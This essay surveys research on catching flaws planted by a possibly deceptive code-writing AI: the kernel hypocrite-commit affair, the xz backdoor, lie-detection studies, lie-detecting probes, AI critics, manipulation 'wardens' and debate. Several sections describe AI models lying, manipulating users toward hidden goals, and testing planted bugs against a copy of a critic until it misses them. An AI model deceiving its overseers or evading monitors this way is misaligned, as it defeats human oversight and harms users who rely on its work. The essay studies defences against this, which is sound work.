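A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that a real attacker wouldn't own up and publish a paper, and thought that such an attacker's patches would most likely never come to light. The board could show that reviewers had let through none of the flawed patches it knew about, but it had no way to count any that remained undiscovered.

Wu and Lu give one catch rate. They say kernel maintainers catch only about 19% of the kind of flaw that reviewers were worst at noticing. That figure must come from their analysis of earlier patches, which were written without harmful intent, because three patches can't produce a rate of 19%.

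That analysis drew on 138 security flaws that small patches had accidentally introduced into the kernel. Wu and Lu thought only about 9% of the flaws should have been obvious to a careful reviewer, and one went unfixed for five years. The 19% therefore applies to honest mistakes that were especially hard to spot. In the earlier notation, it is an estimate of one large m, which a malicious contributor could exploit.

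### What the second review found

The most useful numbers from the affair came from patches that nobody had meant as a test. In April 2021, further faulty patches arrived from the University of Minnesota. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, thought they were another experiment, so he banned the university from contributing and called for a review of everything it had submitted.

Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 of the 435 patches maintainers had accepted over the years were correct. Another 39 were incorrect and still needed fixing, and developers had already repaired a further 25. So about 15% of the accepted patches had errors, although many may have been minor. The university says its people sent all of these patches in good faith.

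The second review therefore found 39 errors that the first had missed. Reviewers miss some errors because they don't look hard enough, and suspicion made them look harder. The second review also took many people; another LWN reader noted that the board thanked 85 developers for their help. The kernel's developers can't review every patch this way, since by Wu and Lu's figures they receive more than 400 bug reports a day by email.

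Kroah-Hartman was wrong about the April patches. Kernel developers had correctly seen that the patches were faulty but had mistaken honest errors for sabotage. Machek pointed out to his colleagues that the university had not deceived anyone in 2021, yet kernel developers were still publicly saying it had sent its commits in bad faith. He asked whether they owed the university an apology too.

A weak reviewer may never expose a deceptive generator, even after catching a flaw it planted, because the flaw may look just like an honest mistake. Developers who withdrew a system after every serious bug would soon have none left, but if they wait for proof of intent, the generator gets many more attempts.

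### The xz backdoor

Two releases of xz, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, contained a planted backdoor in February and March 2024. It could have let an attacker take control of machines through the service that handles remote logins.

The person responsible had contributed to xz for about two years and become one of its maintainers. Wu and Lu had suggested that projects verify contributors' identities and look more closely at patches from people they don't know. By 2024, that rule would have done little, because the project knew this contributor well.

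No reviewer found the backdoor by reading the code. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. He looked into it and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the first affected release. Some test versions of Linux already included the backdoor, but it hadn't reached the stable versions that most servers run.

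Freund wasn't reviewing xz, and if the backdoor had been slightly faster, he might have had no reason to look. The case is encouraging because a flaw has to do something to be useful to an attacker, which gives other people a chance to notice it. But the case can't show how often they do, because nobody knows how many backdoors have gone unnoticed.

### What small programs, tests and restricted languages change

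Wu and Lu also suggested that projects make contributors promise not to introduce bugs on purpose, but a malicious contributor would make the promise and break it. Changes to the code itself, and to how people run it, don't depend on contributors keeping a promise.

Keeping a program small makes slow reading practical. The engineer could require the AI to put everything that decides who gets into an account into a core of 500 lines. At 12 minutes per line, she would need 100 hours to read it instead of 2,000. The core would have to include settings such as the expiry rule for reset links, or the flaw could still be hidden in a configuration file.

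She would also need to ensure that the other 9,500 lines can't interfere with the core. In the xz case, file-compression software gave an attacker a way in through the login service, and few people would have thought to check compression software for that risk. Companies similarly limit what employees they don't fully trust can access. But even a small core doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, as the hard bug in 100 lines of Pvote shows.

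Fatigue and persuasion don't affect tests, but tests cover only the situations that someone tries. Before an election, officials usually cast some sample ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals. Wagner and Yee deliberately chose a bug that this test would miss, and any author who knows the tests can do the same.

Reviewers can take away some of that advantage by picking the test inputs at random after the author has handed over the program, as with the conference organiser's random checks. This works well for flaws that show up often. But if a flaw affects only one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. The organiser also had a full list of requirements to draw from, whereas nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a large program.

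A restricted language can rule out some kinds of flaw. Wu and Lu tried to introduce use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. The kernel's developers write mostly in C, which permits this. Ordinary Python code can't do it, because Python keeps track of which memory is still in use. In such a language, the m for that kind of flaw in the miss rate formula falls to zero, or close to it, whoever wrote the program and whatever they intended. The reviewer can then spend her time on other kinds.

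But Pvote was already written in restricted Python, and five experts still missed the hard bug. A program can handle memory perfectly and still record a vote for the wrong candidate. Ruling that out by machine would require a formal proof, and a person would still have to read the formal statement of what was proved carefully, as with theorems in Lean.

These precautions may be easier to impose on an AI than on human programmers. Few colleagues would agree to rewrite 10,000 working lines as a plain 500-line core in an unfamiliar language so that someone else could read it more easily. An AI could do it in an afternoon, and the engineer could ask again if the result was still too hard to follow. Programs like Pvote would then be much more common. But a deceptive AI would be writing the plain version too, so the engineer would still need to read it slowly.

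## Can people detect lies, and does questioning help?

The engineer could also ask the AI system whether it has hidden a flaw in the password program. If she could tell a lie from an honest answer, she wouldn't need to spend 12 minutes on every line.

Psychologists have spent decades testing how well people detect each other's lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

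The judges believed 61% of true statements and 53% of false ones, a difference of only eight percentage points. Overall, they believed 57% of statements. Researchers call this tendency to believe too often truth bias. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains it with his truth-default theory, in which people presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. In Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014), he argues that this presumption usually serves people well, because most communication is honest, but leaves them vulnerable to the occasional lie.

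### When lies are rare

Lie-detection experiments nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths, a habit that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. The 54% figure depends on that mix. If L is the share of statements that are lies, and judges keep the same habits whatever L is, then:

accuracy = 0.47 × L + 0.61 × (1 − L)

| Share of lies | Judges' accuracy | Accuracy of believing everyone | Share of accusations that are right |
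|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% | 1% |

The judges' accuracy rises as lies become rarer, even though they get no better at spotting lies. Someone who believes every statement is more accurate still, but catches no lies.

Suppose the engineer hears 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. With these habits, she would catch 47 lies and wrongly reject 351 truths. Of the 602 statements she believed, 53 would be lies, or about 9%, compared with 10% of all the statements she heard. Her belief in a statement would therefore be almost no evidence that it was true. If the generator lied every time, she would judge 47% of its statements correctly.

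### Weak cues

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used four meta-analyses to test whether people detect lies badly because they look for the wrong signs, such as a liar avoiding eye contact. In the first, which covered 66 cues in 153 samples, people tended to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact had little to do with their judgements (−0.15), although people say they rely on it.

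Hartwig and Bond then compared the cues that make someone seem deceptive with those that accompany actual lies. The two were substantially correlated, at 0.59 and 0.72 in separate analyses. People rarely use the wrong cues, but even the right ones are weak because liars and honest people behave similarly.

The cues to lying may be even weaker than published studies suggest. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes simulations in which a slight preference for publishing positive results would be enough to produce the existing evidence, even if people had no usable cues at all.

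If the cues are weak, teaching people about them shouldn't help much. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), Hauch, Sporer and colleagues found an average training effect of g = 0.33, about a third of a standard deviation. If untrained people averaged 54% with a standard deviation of 10 points, training would raise the average to about 57%.

Even this may be too optimistic. Brennen and Magnussen point out that people in these experiments judge many statements in a row and can learn what is normal for that set. Someone who has learned that lies tend to be short can then pick out the shorter statements, but an investigator with a single statement has nothing to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen suggest counting only each person's first judgement after training.

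They also describe a widely used method that scores statements on features such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. A threshold that catches 95% of lies also wrongly flags 75% of true statements, while one that flags only 1% of true statements catches fewer than 9% of lies.

### Asking instead of watching

People in these experiments only watch, but police officers in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) were no more accurate when they could ask questions. Thirty criminal investigators, with almost 22 years of service on average, each questioned a mock suspect however they liked and watched a colleague's interrogation on video. The suspects were students, some of whom had bought or sold fake drugs for the experiment. The officers were right 56.7% of the time in both roles, which is not significantly better than chance. Thirty interrogations are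 too few to rule out a modest benefit from asking questions.

*Active Deception Detection*, a 2014 review by Levine, likewise concludes that just talking to someone or asking them questions works about as well for detecting lies as watching them. Using evidence, considering the context of a statement, or encouraging people to confess can work much better.

Poorly chosen questions can also make people worse than chance at detecting lies. In the experiments in *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014), changing the questions raised accuracy from 32% to 73%. Some questions misled federal investigators but not students, so experience doesn't necessarily protect an interviewer from bad questions.

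### The strategic use of evidence

Hartwig and her colleagues developed an interview method that creates differences between liars and honest people, rather than relying on differences that appear on their own. It requires the interviewer to have information that the suspect doesn't know the interviewer has.

Suppose a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene of a crime. The interviewer first plans her questions around that fact. Then, without mentioning the car, she asks the suspect to describe his day in his own words. Next she asks whether he owns a car, what it looks like, whether he used it that day and where he drove it. She waits until the end to reveal what the witness saw and compare it with his answers.

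An innocent suspect who drove past the scene has little reason to leave that out. A guilty one may avoid mentioning it or say he stayed at home. If the interviewer describes the evidence first, both can fit their stories around it, and she has only the weak cues people use when they watch a stranger on video.

Hartwig used a staged theft from a briefcase in a shop to test whether it matters when an interviewer reveals the evidence. The innocent suspects had also visited the shop and touched the briefcase, so the fingerprints and witness statements were accurate for them as well as for the guilty. Students who watched the interviews correctly judged whether a suspect was lying just over 60% of the time when the interviewer revealed the evidence late, and just over 42% of the time when the interviewer revealed it early.

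She then gave 41 police trainees about three hours of training in the method and compared them with 41 who had none. Each questioned one suspect. The trained group was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the others. Their miss rate was 14%, compared with 45%, and they also believed more of the innocent suspects. Of the liars who faced a trained interviewer, 42% still expected to be believed.

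That result is probably near the top of the range. In a later test with 59 US law-enforcement officers, those with training were right 65% of the time and those without it 43%. In another test, five officers interviewed people who had played a computer game as either a terrorist or a builder. Judgements were correct for 67% of liars and 74% of truth-tellers when the officers revealed evidence bit by bit, but no better than chance when they saved it for the end.

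Brennen and Magnussen consider this method by far the most promising for human interviewers. They cite two meta-analyses that found large effects, of 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations. These effects are differences in what people say, though, and a large average difference doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on one person. Innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence too, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further.

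The evidence an interviewer reveals can also be wrong. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* reports that researchers studying this kind of interviewing had assumed it was true. In the paper's experiment, only a minority of interviewers adapted well when a suspect contradicted incorrect evidence.

### The quiz cheats

*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports the highest accuracy. Students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The students could look at the answers when the researcher left the room. Nobody told them to cheat or lie, which makes the experiment more realistic than those that assign people to lie.

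In the first study, one expert interrogator who trained police and military staff interviewed 33 students for about four minutes each. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that he asked the students how they had known the answers, how someone might have cheated, and what their partner would say in the next interview. He also warned that there would be an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad.

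He judged all 33 correctly, but only four had cheated, so he would have been right 88% of the time if he had believed everyone. All four confessed before the interview ended, and nobody confessed falsely.

The second study is more informative because cheating was more common. Five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews in their own styles, and cheating had occurred in 40 of the cases. The agents were right about whether it had occurred in 87 cases, or 97.8%. But they got confessions in 34 of the 40 cheating cases, again none of them false. Someone who believed every confession and every denial would have been right in 83 cases, or 93.3%.

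The agents therefore gave four more correct answers than that rule alone would have. Assuming that they believed the confessions, they identified at least four of the six cheating cases in which nobody confessed. That is a good result, but six cases are too few to show how well experts can recognise a liar who keeps lying.

Students who watched recordings of the interviews also did well. They were right 79.1% of the time in the first study and 93.6% in the second, almost exactly what the simple rule about confessions would give. This suggests that the agents' skill lay mainly in getting people to confess. The study had no comparison group of ordinary interviewers, so it can't show how much of that skill came from the agents' experience.

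The students also had little to lose by admitting they had cheated on a quiz. A spy or a murderer has much stronger reasons to keep denying guilt. Pressure that makes guilty people confess can also make innocent people confess.

### Questioning a language model

An engineer can save an AI system's state just before asking a question, then return to that state and ask again as often as she likes. A police officer can't do this with a suspect. Because each attempt starts from the same saved state, the system gives each answer with no record of the others.

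*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) explains that inconsistency between interviews normally doesn't reveal human lies, because liars prepare and deliberately repeat the same story. To make that harder, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, asked about central and minor details, demanded quick answers and repeated the interview a week later without warning. Copies of a model have no memory of one another's stories to repeat.

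If every copy of the model can read the same program and the same earlier conversation, each may work out the same lie on its own. Honest copies can also disagree, because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. The engineer would have to measure how much the model's honest answers vary.

She could also use evidence strategically. Suppose a log that the AI can't alter shows that the AI edited the configuration file just before finishing. She asks how the reset links expire, which files affect this, and whether it changed any settings late in the work. She mentions the log only after it answers. She could also show the log to half of the copies at the start and compare their answers with the others'.

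If the copies that don't know about the log fail to mention the configuration file, she still can't be sure the AI is deceptive, because a model may misdescribe its own work by mistake. But she now knows which file to open, which is more useful than a verdict on the AI's honesty. The method works less well if the AI expects her to have a log, and a capable AI probably would, since descriptions of this interview technique are public.

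The technique of soliciting a confession is harder to apply to AI. The quiz interviewer could threaten an investigation and offer a less shameful excuse. A language model may not fear exposure, and one trained to please people may confess to something it didn't do.

Researchers have found other ways to get the truth out of a model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that avoid or misstate facts on censored subjects. In the usual chat format, DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.3 out of 100 for honesty, and 37.6% of its responses contained lies. When the researchers had it continue a text instead, its honesty score rose to 82.6 and the share of responses containing lies fell to 5.6%. Qwen3.5-397B's honesty score rose from 27.1 to 75.6.

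These models evidently had the information but withheld it in ordinary conversation. That is encouraging, because a reviewer can work around this habit without having to recognise a lie. But the researchers already knew the facts, so they could tell which answers to trust. A model pursuing its own aim might also lie in every format.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity while it answers, rather than the answer itself. *Did you lie?* (2026) follows up by asking the model whether it has just lied, and has it reply yes or no. A probe, the kind of small detector that Wen and colleagues tried on flawed code, then reads the model's activity at that one-word reply. The researchers set the probe to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

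The probe's median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82 on a varied set of lies and honest answers. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so it doesn't depend on how common lies are. To score 0.82, the probe must catch at least 64% of the lies, even if it passes every honest answer. Asking instead whether the model had been honest or truthful gave 0.79.

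That beats the human average, though on different material, but the probe is still far from reliable when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a lie, and the probe catches 64% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. In 100,000 answers, it would catch 64 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so only 6% of its alarms would be right. The engineer could use the alarms to decide which answers to check first, but not as proof that an answer is a lie.

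People may also ignore accurate warnings. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people verdicts from a supposed AI lie detector on statements about events such as car accidents. People followed the detector more when it was 89% accurate than when it was 54% accurate. But the more confident a verdict was, the more they deviated from it, especially when it accused someone of lying. Their involvement either worsened the detector's performance or left it unchanged. This may be partly because accusing a person of lying is socially risky, and reviewers might be less reluctant to accuse a machine.

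Probes would be most valuable for lies that leave no trace in the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives models a question with a hint, such as an answer key, that can lead them to give an answer they don't believe. The researchers repeat each prompt up to 16 times to collect honest and deceptive answers to the same question, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the topic. They discard answers that mention the key. They then ask the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and write its reply for it. Finally, they test whether a probe can use the model's activity during that reply to distinguish the honest cases from the deceptive ones.

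In a separate test on political censorship, they had another AI model score answers from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness and kept only those above 90 or below 10. That leaves out half-truths, which a careful deceiver might prefer. (A further test used models with hidden goals, which researchers also look for in audits.)

It is also unclear whether a probe that works on one kind of lie works on another. *Liars' Bench*, a dataset of honest and lying replies, includes replies in which models deny knowing something because the user has said they want to cause harm, and others in which models contradict an earlier description of themselves. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), researchers used this data to study lie detection in four models and trained a separate probe for each. Neither kind of lie is much like concealing a flaw from an engineer. To train a probe to detect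 such concealment, developers would need examples they already knew were lies.

Even a perfect lie detector could miss flaws in the work of a generator that was selected for winning approval. If the engineer asked the generator whether the password program was safe, it could wrongly say yes and believe its answer.

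## Do AI-written critiques help people find planted flaws?

The engineer can give the program to a critic instead of relying on the generator's account of it. This can work even if the generator wrongly believes its program is safe. Researchers test critics by planting flaws, much as Yee and Wagner tested the Pvote reviewers.

### Misleading summaries

Research on this question began with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI researchers, including Leike, trained a language model to criticise summaries. Paid workers first wrote questions about stories and articles, such as what a story's setting was, and answered each with a short summary. The model learned to imitate these summaries. The workers then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the model learned to imitate those too. They also marked which of the model's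 own critiques were helpful. Because a single model learned all these tasks, the critic had the same knowledge as the summary writer.

In the main test, reviewers listed as many flaws as they could in a summary of a passage. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques written by the model. Each summary came from the model, from a person doing an honest job, or from the same person trying to mislead. The researchers asked for the misleading summaries to contain serious flaws that readers would take a long time to notice, such as contradicting an obscure part of the text or leaving out an important detail. The writers recorded each planted flaw and later checked whether reviewers had found it.

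| Misleading summaries | Reviewers alone | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With AI-written critiques, reviewers' miss rate for planted flaws fell from 73% to 55%. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But reviewers with critiques still missed more than half of the flaws, even though they were told to take enough time to find nearly everything.

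The evidence is less direct for natural flaws. Reviewers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries when they worked alone and in 78% when they had its critiques. Nobody had a list of the flaws in these summaries, so the figures don't give a miss rate. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, although reviewers also reported more serious flaws.

The result supports Leike's view that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, because the share of valid criticisms barely changed. It doesn't show that this holds for work people can't judge alone, since a person could review each summary in about ten minutes or less. The critic had also learned from critiques by the same pool of workers, so its critiques may have suited them unusually well.

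### Recognising a flaw without stating it

A critic might be able to tell that a summary is bad without being able to say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries in answer to the same question and compared three ways of choosing between them:

- **Generating:** pick one at random, which gives the model's ordinary quality.
- **Discriminating:** ask the model how likely each summary is to contain a flaw, and keep the one with the lower probability.
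- **Critiquing:** have the model criticise each summary, have a person judge whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and keep the summary with the less serious problem.

People then judged the quality of the summaries that each method kept. Discriminating worked better than critiquing, so the model seemed to detect flaws that were missing from its critiques. The gap was about the same for small and large models.

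Among artificial tasks with known answers, discriminating also did better on logic puzzles, but critiquing did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. This comparison favors critiquing, because the model can guess at a flaw and a person, or a check against the answer key, rules out the wrong guesses.

A model might recognise a flaw without stating it for several reasons. It may rely on a pattern that is hard to put into words, just as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how. It may also be right for a reason unrelated to the flaw, such as recognising the writing style of a worker whose summaries are often poor. A model that has learned to imitate human critiques is also unlikely to mention a flaw that no human reviewer would mention.

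The gap also appeared with planted flaws. When comparing honest summaries with misleading ones, the largest model identified the misleading one more often by directly estimating whether a summary was flawed than by using a score based on its best critique. Writing more critiques helped but didn't close the gap.

A warning that the password program is probably flawed, with no details, would give the engineer a reason to keep looking but nothing specific to check. These experiments also measured only what a model failed to put into words. A critic with its own aims could leave out a flaw it could easily describe, and the engineer couldn't tell whether it was unable to describe the flaw or had chosen not to.

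### Bugs planted in code

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stronger critic called CriticGPT, based on a model in OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated AI critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF, which can also teach a generator to hide its errors.

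McAleese and colleagues kept some of the planted bugs for testing. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the same code. They could run it and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, both caught many more of the planted bugs than these contractors did. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. The researchers think some people could surely beat the critics, but these contractors were typical of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT.

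The researchers used natural bugs in ChatGPT's code to test whether people and CriticGPT do better together than separately. These bugs were easier to find than planted ones because a reviewer had already caught each one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique covered the serious problems more completely than contractors working alone, but no more completely than CriticGPT did by itself. They made its critiques more accurate by deleting some of the invented bugs and trivial complaints, but the edited critiques still contained more of these than critiques people wrote alone.

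A critic that reports more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to invent some. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but include more invented ones. At the same rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints, people working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than CriticGPT did alone at any setting. The researchers didn't know which setting would help reviewers most.

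CriticGPT also found problems that people had overlooked in ordinary ChatGPT answers. When it reported a problem in an answer that one person had rated "flawless", a second person checked the answer and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged.

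Results on planted bugs complicate the idea that models recognise more flaws than they state. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models only to say whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Writing out a critique may help a model find a flaw that it would miss if it gave only a verdict.

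The critics did not significantly help people with very hard programming problems. ChatGPT attempted each problem many times until it had produced both a correct and an incorrect solution. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. The researchers suspect that the critics failed because finding the solutions had taken far more computing than writing the critiques. Nobody had planted these errors or chosen them to fool the critic, so a critic can fail on a hard enough problem even when the AI that wrote the solution isn't trying to mislead anyone.

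### What reviewers do with the critic's list

AI critics have since become common. At one software company, bots came to review most code changes. Whether these critics help human reviewers depends partly on whether the reviewers keep looking for flaws themselves.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 29 developers and 12 small programs, in which the researchers had planted 48 flaws. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, such as a comment that didn't match the code, and the rest were errors in how the code worked. Developers who reviewed a program alone found a median of 50% of its planted flaws. Those who started from a ChatGPT review also found a median of 50%, although ChatGPT's reviews already pointed out 42% of the flaws on average.

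If the developers had searched as thoroughly as they did alone, and their findings had been unrelated to ChatGPT's, the two together would have caught about 70%. Instead, the developers kept 89% of the AI's points and looked mostly at the places it had mentioned, and they saved no time. Across all reviews, developers who started from ChatGPT's comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone. The engineer may therefore be less likely to open the configuration file if the AI's critique doesn't mention it than if she had no critique.

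Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own. That could work well if people and the AI find different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 179 sets of proposed code changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that people had raised. About 40% of its additional points were meaningful, but the reviewer would still have to sort through the other 60%.

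Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied what kind of help keeps people's own judgement useful. An AI fact-checker and paid workers both judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

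Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the workers also saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict or reasoning. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much when it was wrong. With practice, the workers became more accurate without help. The evidence then stopped helping them, and assistance that included the AI's judgement made them less accurate.

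This method depends on the AI fact-checker being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. By the figures above, it was also wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that it judged more confidently, and no person checked those. These errors were natural, but a generator that could predict where the fact-checker would be confidently wrong could put all its errors there.

### A warden for conversations

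A critic can also watch for attempts to persuade the reviewer. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, May 2026) tested an AI "warden" that reads a person's conversation with another AI and privately warns the person of possible manipulation. The warden can't block or change anything the other AI writes.

Each of the 120 participants had four conversations with an AI. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could access, picked a business plan to present and invested in one of three funds. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with high fees. In the other two, it gave honest help. Some participants had a warden throughout and others had none. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than Gemini 3 Flash, which played the other AI.

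The manipulative AI got the decision it wanted in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access, 38 for business plans and 19 for hiring, though the hiring result wasn't statistically significant.

False warnings also led people to reject good advice. When the AI was honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. In the hiring conversations, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. In the file conversations, the harm was smaller than it looks, because people who refused access to a folder usually offered the specific files instead.

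Whether a warden is worthwhile therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If a share a of conversations is manipulative, and every bad decision does equal harm, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when:

35 × a > 8.6 × (1 − a)

This holds when a is above about 20%. If manipulation is rarer, the warden does more harm than good unless falling for manipulation is much worse than rejecting good advice. It may well be that much worse if the user is manipulated into giving an AI access to all of their files.

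Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a language model took the person's place. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting reduced manipulation from 34.7% to 13.5%. One as capable as the manipulator reduced it only a little further, to 10.8%. Warnings that explained the problem worked much better than bare alerts. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much they would help real people.

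### A generator that knows the critic

None of these experiments used a generator that could study the critic and choose what to hide from it. The writers of the misleading summaries were trying to fool human readers, and the manipulative AI's published instructions didn't mention a warden. If the AI had known about one, it could have avoided the false urgency, guilt and growing pressure that the warden's instructions list as warning signs. The hiring result suggests that a warden is less useful when manipulation looks like a normal exchange of arguments.

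When contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT, they could try each one on an earlier critic. The researchers asked them to check that this critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Some of the bugs behind CriticGPT's good results were therefore selected because they got past an earlier critic, though none were selected against the final version.

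The rule was also lenient. A bug that a critic catches two times in three would pass about 70% of the time, compared with about 4% if the rule required the critic to miss it in all three attempts. A generator with a copy of the final critic could run hundreds of such tests and keep only the flaws that the critic never mentions.

Suppose a critic always catches 90% of possible flaws and always misses the other 10%. A contractor who plants flaws without knowing which ones the critic misses gets about 10% of them past it. A generator that can test flaws on a copy of the critic needs about ten tries to find one that works, and can then use it every time. The engineer would have to find that flaw herself, and the experiment with the 29 developers suggests that the critic's list might draw her attention elsewhere.

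Developers could keep the critic secret, change it often or train it against the generator. McAleese and colleagues twice updated the critic that contractors worked against, and trained CriticGPT on bugs that earlier critics had sometimes missed. They knew which bugs those were because the contractors had recorded every bug they planted. With a deceptive generator, developers would have no such record of what the critic had missed.

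## Does setting AIs against each other protect the judge?

If a generator might learn its critic's weaknesses, developers can keep training the critic too. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a procedure called debate, which trains two equally capable AIs to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. The AI that convinces the judge earns the reward, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

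### How a debate works

Suppose one AI claims that the password program it wrote is safe, and a second AI tries to show the engineer that it isn't. The second AI says that reset links never expire. The first quotes a line in the main file that sets a one-hour limit. The second replies that a configuration file switches the limit off, and the first denies it. The engineer can now settle the dispute by opening that file instead of reading 10,000 lines of code.

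*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a dispute about some code narrows to which version of a software library the company is running. An opponent that invents a bug should lose too, because the code's author can reply. The author has no such chance to rebut false alarms from an ordinary critic.

Debate rests on the conjecture that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A false claim conflicts with the facts somewhere, so a liar has to defend it with more false claims, each of which gives the opponent something new to attack. If the conjecture holds, telling the truth is the best way for either AI to win, and the judge only needs to be right about the last small question in dispute.

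A long calculation shows how much work this can save. Suppose the author claims a result that took 1,024 steps, and the opponent says it is wrong. The author states what the calculation had produced by step 512. If the final result is wrong, either that value is wrong or a later step is, so the opponent chooses which half to examine. After ten such choices, one step is left, and the judge checks it herself. A calculation of a million steps would need about twenty choices.

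Irving and his co-authors proved that, in an idealised debate, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP. But the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that one of them argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) calls the second assumption strong, since people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI.

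### Debates in front of human judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate on science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues used to study RLHF. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. For each question, two AIs debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers, and was assigned the wrong one half the time.

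Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. One side of every debate argued for the wrong answer, so that side won 12% of the time. Judges with a single adviser did worse when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Since their average was 78%, they must have accepted the wrong answer between 22% and 44% of the time in those cases.

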